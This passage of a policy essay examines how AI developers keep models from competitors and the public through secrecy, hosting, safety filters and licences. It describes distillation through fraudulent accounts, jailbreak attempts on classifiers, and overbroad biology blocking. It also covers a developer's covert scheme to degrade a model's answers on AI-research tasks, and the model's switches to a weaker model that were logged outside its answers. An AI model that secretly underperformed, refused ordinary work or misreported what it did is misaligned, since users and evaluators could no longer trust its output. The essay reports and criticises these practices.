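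DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper on its training, so OpenAI's secrecy no longer kept the approach from anyone. If DeepSeek had kept its work secret, OpenAI would still have lost its monopoly, but the public wouldn't have learned the method. Matching scores may still exaggerate how completely DeepSeek had caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

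### Movement of staff and ideas

A researcher who leaves takes her understanding of the method with her, and colleagues who stay may talk to friends elsewhere. Trade secret law forbids her to hand the method over, but enforcement is slow. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026, when the information in the files was at least two and a half years old.

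Most of the knowledge people take to a new job is harder to trace than a file. A new employee who knows that three approaches failed can save her employer months by advising against them, without disclosing anything a court would consider a document.

Ideas and people also move in both directions. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with less computing power, but Epoch AI notes that many others move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. According to the essay, borrowed ideas probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they have to work out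 much for themselves.

A rival that learns the whole method on the day Kestrel comes out must still train a model with it, which might take three months. Kestrel would therefore stay exclusive longer than the method used to train it, unless somebody copied the model directly.

A rule could slow this leak by restricting where researchers may work or whom they may talk to. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements makes secrets leak faster. A law that tied researchers to their jobs would help developers withhold methods and models, but it would also make it harder for researchers to refuse a developer's demands.

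### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones by training the small model to give answers similar to the large one's on a great many questions. A rival can do the same with a hosted model by paying for access, although the developer's terms normally forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic blocked an account, another replaced it.

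Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This produces training examples even when a developer hides the model's real chain of thought. Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers, so that a rival could train its own model by trial and error, using Claude's grades as feedback. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

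The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and that industry partners had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it cites distillation as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

Anthropic's count doesn't measure how much ability the exchanges transferred. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil its reasoning into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the smaller the copy, the more ability it loses. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Copies may also do well on the tests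 their makers had in mind and badly on other tasks. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

The argument became diplomatic after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had switched between access routes to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that sanctions were possible (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

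A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The dates show that Moonshot can't have built K3 from Fable alone. But Moonshot could still have done a final round of training on Fable's answers, which takes far less time than pretraining, or copied from older Claude models earlier.

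Users had also noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original architecture. Even Dean Ball, a critic of K3 who works at OpenAI, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

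Anthropic later said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass Kimi users' questions to Claude and present the replies as Kimi's own. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that Anthropic found nearly 300,000 such requests in one case. If this is true, some of the answers those users admired came from Claude. But it can't explain K3's performance when people download its weights and run it on their own machines.

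Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concludes that nobody outside knows what share of K3's abilities came from distillation. For a developer deciding whether to host Kestrel, that uncertainty matters less than the fact that others can train on any useful answer the model gives. Limiting who may use Kestrel prevents this in a way that keeping the weights secret doesn't, but it also means fewer customers.

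### Leaks and theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model at once. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later an anonymous user on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 in all to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and use them to train the same version to follow instructions.

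Meta had given many people complete copies, so its control depended on the least careful of them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has fewer people to trust but must still keep intruders out. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, each of which should probably defeat attackers of a given strength.

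| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

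Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. A developer at the third level can expect to keep Kestrel from a criminal gang but not from a determined government.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying them takes about six hours at a gigabit per second, and 26 days at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives security staff time to notice a theft. This limit would not protect the Kestrel method, which a thief could take by photographing a page of notes.

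SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft causes death or injury, so a theft that physically harms nobody could go unreported.

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the equipment that holds them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must name the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. Protection against those attackers corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the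 most powerful closed models, but abandoned it that May, before developers had to comply.

These rules improve the developer's security without giving its researchers any more say, and may leave them with less. The third level is meant to stop insiders, who are mostly the researchers themselves, so a secure developer restricts which staff can access the weights and monitors those who do.

### How far open models trail

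All four leaks operate together, and if each has a steady rate, the rates add up. Suppose rediscovery runs at 0.25 per month, as in the example with five groups, and the other leaks together add 0.15. The average wait falls from 4 months to 2.5. A rule that stops three of the groups cuts rediscovery to 0.10 per month, which lengthens the wait to 1/(0.10 + 0.15) = 4 months. If rediscovery were the only leak, the same rule would lengthen the wait to 10 months.

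Nobody can observe these rates for secret methods, but researchers can measure a related quantity, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that this lag averaged four months from January through May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found the latest date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better.

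The gap depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous test. Under a stricter test, where the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the gap is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased.

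In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to estimate how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Tests in 2025 had shown gaps of 6–10 months.

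AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The results also can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

Later evidence suggests that the gap in hacking has stopped shrinking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at writing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6–7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the small rise from AISI's figure may not reflect a real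 change.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. A distilled model learns best what appears often in the original model's answers, and American developers try to stop their models from answering dangerous hacking requests. If distillation is the reason, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities, though the K3 tests can't establish this.

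The gap starts when a closed model comes out and ends when somebody chooses to publish weights, so it doesn't measure how long a secret lasts. The developer may have built the model long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before its release. The publication of weights can also be delayed. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A closed rival, or a state that has stolen the weights, may have the same ability months before the public does.

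### Whether a few months matter

Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that a ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while". He was writing about Fable, which Anthropic shut off days after its release because the US government had classified it as a dangerous weapon. He assumes that other leading models are a few months behind Fable and that open models are less than a year behind.

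The measurements support his dates. Whether the delay is useful depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose some companies repair half of their remaining vulnerable machines every month, while hospitals take six months to repair half of theirs. After 4 months, about 6% of the companies' machines are still vulnerable, compared with 63% of the hospitals'. After 10 months, the companies have almost none left and the hospitals have 31%. Extending the wait from 4 months to 10 therefore helps slower defenders most, but it doesn't help those who never update their equipment.

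Schneier also treats the delay as happening once. If open models stay four months behind, defenders get four months' warning of each new ability, as long as developers keep withholding the weights. AISI regards the gap as time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Those abilities will probably also be cheaper by then. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

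Patching is getting harder to do safely. The makers of the Firefox web browser publish repairs in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a criminal with modest funds can now use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Software makers can respond by keeping repairs secret for the days until the update ships.

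A short lead may matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that a temporary advantage in computing power could become permanent if models begin to improve their successors. He is writing about America's lead over China, and his argument gives developers a reason to hurry as well as to keep secrets. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety work, as Anthropic said it was doing when it delayed its next model by six weeks.

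Schneier is right that secrecy can't keep an ability out of criminals' hands for good, and a policy that relied on it for more than a year would probably fail. But four months is plenty of time to fix flaws that take weeks to repair, if people start at once. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Defenders also need to use the withheld model while it is still ahead. If Kestrel's developer shows it to nobody, the people who write software for hospitals will learn what it can do at the same time as criminals.

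## Keeping a model on the developer's servers

Kestrel's developer can host the model and let makers of hospital software use it without giving anyone a copy. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled arrangement "structured access" and compares it to a keycard that opens some rooms in a building.

He divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building another like it. Hosting alone prevents much of this because users never have the weights, although they can still train a copy on the model's answers.

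Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for keeping it on the developer's servers. In 2019, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found replacement code online could use the whole chatbot, and the release was useless to everyone else.

### From application to withdrawal

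Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes one such scheme. Approved users get Claude models with weaker safeguards against hacking. To prove its identity, a hospital software maker that applied would first give its legal name, address and registration number, and the employee who applied would show a passport or similar document and perhaps take a live selfie. Applicants who want to do riskier work need more evidence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

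The company would then accept terms that forbid extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, among other things. Approval would cover only work on the company's own code, products and infrastructure. To test its customers' systems too, it would need separate approval, and those customers could not send requests to the model or see its raw output.

When the company starts work, separate AI systems called classifiers check its requests for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic adjusts the classifiers for three tiers of users.

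| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

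Anthropic also records requests and answers, which it keeps for 30 days by default with its strongest models, though it exempts some organisations. These records help it detect an attack spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

If Anthropic sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". It can also switch off a whole model, as it did with two in June 2026 on a government order. But these steps only stop further use. If the hospital software maker had already used Kestrel to write an exploit, it would still have the exploit. When a single answer could do great harm, careful vetting therefore matters more than being able to cut off access.

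The developer holds nearly all these powers. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier, but the programme gives no role to the researchers who built the model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic developed this system after a much simpler one. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public.

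Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners with access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked them to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

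Anthropic restricted the findings as well as the model. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description that gives attackers no useful information. Once the software maker has repaired the flaw, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can check that it produces the same code, which proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April.

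By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Each new member had to meet security requirements before starting. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital software company would have struggled to meet that standard. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, so a programme with about 200 members left out most of the people it was meant to help.

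Anthropic kept changing the terms. On 9 June it replaced the model with Mythos 5, cut the price by more than half and began requiring that data be retained for 30 days. In October it introduced the three tiers and moved the existing partners into the Specialized tier. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both security teams and vetted life scientists could apply.

Hosting also let Anthropic sell the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on the same day as Mythos 5, is the same underlying model with more safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full abilities. Anthropic had kept Mythos from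 the public for two months because it did not yet trust its filters, whereas OpenAI began rolling out Astra to customers within days of announcing the rating.

### What filters block and miss

When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even a small percentage can include many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter flags 99 of them along with 4% of the innocent ones. That is about 40,000 innocent sessions, so only about one flagged session in 400 is malicious. A looser filter would flag fewer innocent users but miss more attackers.

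Determined users can also get round filters. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and tries to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch people before they use one widely. Filters therefore need to be backed by monitoring and by someone who can close accounts.

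Anthropic's caution affected biologists most. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. The day after the release, asking "What is protein?" switched users to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In July a biodefence writer still could not get Fable to help with anything related to biology, including interpreting some spectroscopy data (*Five Things*, 2026).

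Anthropic's defence is that beneficial and harmful biology can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions got most of the benefit. Fable still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

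Anthropic's own scientists could use Mythos 5 for drug design. In its launch announcement, the company said that the model had sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and that they were investigating strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. An outside laboratory working on the same proteins had to use a weaker model unless Anthropic admitted it to a programme for vetted biologists.

### The dispute over AI research

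A paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, caused more anger than the biology filters. In the paragraph, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces, Anthropic disclosed that it had added measures to make Fable less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples of this work were software for the first stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and chip design. Unlike the other safeguards, these measures would "not be visible to the user".

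According to the card, Anthropic could alter a request before it reached the model, use steering vectors (numbers added to the network's internal signals to push its behaviour in some direction), or attach a small set of extra weights trained to change the answers. With any of these methods, Fable's answers would still appear to be its best, so a researcher whose experiment failed would not know whether to blame the idea or the model's help. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

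Researchers and policy experts began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way, and said Anthropic was opposed to science. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its top model to advance the frontier. He thought the policy would make the balance of power more unequal without stopping the dangerous work.

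Anthropic apologised on the evening of 10 June, the day after the release, and said it would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and let users see that it had done so. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic had wanted to release Fable quickly with few false alarms. The company warned that the visible version might block more innocent requests. A reader of Lambert's blog soon complained that a question about an obscure 2012 paper had triggered it.

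After the reversal, Anthropic no longer kept the limit secret, but it didn't remove it. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category. In October Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed "a narrow set" of AI development tasks, including distributed training and AI chip design, that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, would hand over to a weaker model. Anthropic charges for these requests even when it blocks them before Fable produces any output. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a researcher may also have to pay for a request blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, mentions only safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic has removed the limit on AI development.

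### Safety measure or protection from competitors

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable might help other developers build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. It had raised this concern in a risk report in February, four months before the release, although it was unsure how serious the danger was. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* adds two further motives. One is profit, since a company gains little by selling competitors the tool they need to catch up. The other is that a developer with a long lead can more easily pause later and spend the time on safety.

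All these motives could lead to the same filter, so the best evidence would come from cases where they would lead to different decisions. Suppose a competitor with safeguards as good as Anthropic's asked for an exemption. Anthropic could grant it if safety were its only concern, but would refuse if it were worried about its market position, because the competitor could still take its customers. Anthropic's terms of service forbid anyone to use Claude to develop competing models, however safely, which favours the commercial explanation.

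Anthropic's treatment of its own researchers is also evidence about its motives, as Howard saw. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own use of the model is part of the danger. Yet in June it announced no limit for its staff comparable to the one for outsiders. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait that it announced in November put Anthropic at some disadvantage, so they support the view that it acted for safety. But the wait for its staff is temporary, while the limit on outsiders had no end date.

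A limit is also better evidence of a company's motives when it costs the company a lot of business. Anthropic's limit on AI development affected 0.03% of traffic, so it cost little business. The biology filters annoyed far more customers, few of whom compete with Anthropic. The company also gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its main competitors, for security work. The limits on hacking and biology therefore look mainly like safety measures, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in drug design. The limit on AI development could easily be both a safety measure and protection against competitors. Internal records from before the release, showing what the limit's designers expected it to prevent, would be better evidence than any public statement.

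Transformer argues that motives shouldn't matter much and that the real question is who gets to decide. Shevlane anticipated this complaint in his account of structured access. He doubts that publishing the weights would share out the developer's power, because users would be free to do as they liked with the model but would gain no power over how others used it. To share that power, he says, a government or another outside body has to help set the rules for access. Motives would still matter then, because the outside body would need to find out whether a limit made anyone safer, and the developer would have most of the evidence.

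### Studying a model that someone else controls

Many outside researchers need hosted models to measure what the models can do, not to build anything, and Fable's filters got in their way. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. It sometimes switched to Opus in the middle of a task and recorded the change in a separate log instead of in its answer. An evaluator who didn't check the log would have credited Fable with the weaker model's work. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

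The hidden version of the limit on AI development would have been worse. How well Fable could improve other models is among the most important questions about it, and researchers studying that question might have measured a deliberately weakened Fable and reported that there was little to worry about.

Developers can also retire a model that researchers still need. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. Without it, nobody could have repeated those experiments exactly. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept Codex available to them, but it was not obliged to.

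### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is for developers to exempt researchers they have vetted. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* proposes that academics and non-profit staff should get Fable without the safeguards after an identity check like the ones banks make. Lambert says he lost more trust over the secrecy than he would have over an open restriction, but he also thinks science depends on independent people testing one another's ideas, which can't happen if only the leading companies have the best tools. Anthropic's verification programmes for security and the life sciences show that vetting is practical, but neither covers AI development.

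A company that runs its own programme can favour friendly applicants and drop critical ones. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and use common standards to decide who may do what with them. He also thinks governments could require developers to let outside researchers study how their models work. A researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results without handing over the weights. The researcher would have to trust the developer to run the tool honestly, so an auditor should be able to repeat some of the runs.

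Legal safe harbours are meant to protect researchers who test a model's safeguards without the developer's permission. Developers' terms usually forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so these researchers may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They also wanted protection against suspension, perhaps with an independent body to hear appeals. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue a researcher or close her account.

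A statutory safe harbour would be stronger than a developer's promise, because the developer could not cancel it after an embarrassing result. It would have to exclude people who test a safeguard by carrying out a real attack, or who publish a working jailbreak before the developer can respond. It would not have helped the biologists or Lambert, because it would protect people from punishment but would not make the model answer them.

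Requiring developers to share data could help show whether their filters are fair. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve researchers to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar duty for hosted models could cover how often each filter acts, what kinds of users it stops, and how many blocks are found on review to be mistakes. Researchers could then check Anthropic's 0.03% and see whether it consisted of competitors or graduate students. The regulator would need to keep individual conversations private, but counts would be enough for most of these questions.

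Public computing would make researchers less dependent on any developer's permission. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster in California, called CalCompute, if the legislature pays for it. The cluster is unlikely to be big enough to train a leading model, so researchers would mostly use it to train smaller models and to run ones whose weights are public. These models would be some months behind the best, but researchers could look inside them, alter them and keep the same version for as long as an experiment required.

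## What can still be controlled once model weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model has the same freedom to use it as a researcher does, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can still attach a licence, rely on whatever laws bind the people who have the copies, and build safeguards into the weights before release.

Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes the weights under a licence that forbids military use and unauthorised hacking. A security consultancy in Lyon accepts the terms, downloads Kestrel and fine-tunes it on reports of old attacks, which also makes it refuse fewer requests. The consultancy posts its version online with the licence attached. An anonymous user copies that version to another website without the licence. A hobbyist then merges the copy with another company's chatbot, also built from Kestrel. This requires no training, because the hobbyist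 only averages the two models' weights. A criminal gang in a country that ignores foreign court orders runs the merged model on its own machines.

| Step | Licence | Law | Safeguard in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Binds the consultancy, which accepted it | Developer's duties apply, mostly before release | Works as trained |
| Fine-tuning | Still binds the consultancy | Consultancy takes on duties only if the change is very large | May disappear |
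| Re-upload | New users have agreed to nothing | A court or regulator can put pressure on the website | Whatever is left goes with the copy |
| Merging | Two sets of terms may conflict | Hard to say who is responsible | Unpredictable |
| Use abroad | Needs a willing foreign court | Needs a willing foreign government | Works as it would at home |

The licence depends on each person passing it on, so one careless or dishonest user can stop it from reaching later users. A safeguard built into the weights doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but anyone who has the weights can attack it. Merging models can also undo the safeguard by accident. Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods pass on a model's bad behaviour along with its expertise.

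### How behavioural-use licences work

A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and alter software but forbids specified uses, whereas ordinary open-source licences allow any use. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) recommends such licences to developers who want to share their work while keeping some control over its use.

Some of their sample clauses, such as a ban on imitating a person's voice to damage that person's reputation, come from ethical guidelines. Others come from a model's known weaknesses. For example, a clause could ban using a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States to forecast anywhere else, because a wrong storm warning might lead to deaths. The researchers who built a model know its weaknesses best, so if their employer adopts clauses of this second kind, they have a practical way to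 influence how the model is used.

The licence covers later versions by requiring each user to impose the same restrictions on the next. The one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 also counts a new model as a derivative if someone trained it on the original's outputs to make it perform similarly, so on paper the terms still cover distilled models. It reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the licensor cannot reach a copy on somebody else's computer.

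These licences are common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that around 40,000 software and model repositories used them by the end of 2023, five years after the idea first appeared. The models included Llama 2, Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM. The researchers want standard wording, because many slightly different terms confuse users, but would allow special clauses in fields such as medicine. Their count measures adoption of the licences and not compliance, which is much harder to measure.

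Only the owner of the rights, or someone it appoints, can sue over a breach, and for Kestrel the owner is the developer. The six researchers can't sue, and neither can a hospital that the gang attacks, though it may have other claims against the gang. The developer also has to discover the breach. Contractor and colleagues suggest requiring audits or regular reports of use. The consultancy might provide these, but the gang would not.

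Vague terms cause trouble even with honest users. The software for JSON, a widely used data format, came with the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". As Contractor and colleagues remark, most users can probably convince themselves that they aren't doing evil.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that most of these terms would survive a lawsuit in the United States. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear breaches. For example, people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its terms prohibited.

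**Copyright.** A software licence has force because copying the software without permission infringes copyright. US copyright protects only what a human author creates, and an algorithm sets the billions of numbers in a model's weights. People choose the data and the training method, but Henderson and Lemley compare this to a customer instructing an artist, which doesn't make the customer an author. The weights are also functional, like a procedure, and copyright doesn't cover procedures. Compiled software is just as unreadable, but copyright covers it because it translates code that a programmer wrote. Copyright probably also protects the program that runs the model, but users can easily replace that program.

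In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed that US copyright requires a human author. That case concerned a picture that a computer made, so the question about weights is still open.

A developer without copyright can still sue people for breach of contract, but only if they agreed to the contract. The consultancy clicked to accept the terms, but the hobbyist found Kestrel on a page that had none. Copyright binds everyone, so losing it matters a great deal when people pass the weights on to others.

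Federal copyright law may also override the contract. It blocks state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, even when the material itself has no copyright. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In 1996 one federal appeals court upheld a licence on a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which didn't own the lyrics it published, that Google had copied them in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley think that under the 2022 court's approach, bans on building a competing model would be the most likely to be blocked. Bans on fraud or impersonation would be more likely to survive, because they restrict what people do with a model rather than the copying of it.

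**Remedies.** Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a developer that gives its model away may have trouble proving one. Copyright would solve this, since an American court can award up to $150,000, without proof of loss, for deliberate infringement of a registered work. A court could order a person who broke the contract to stop, but the order wouldn't retrieve copies that other people already have.

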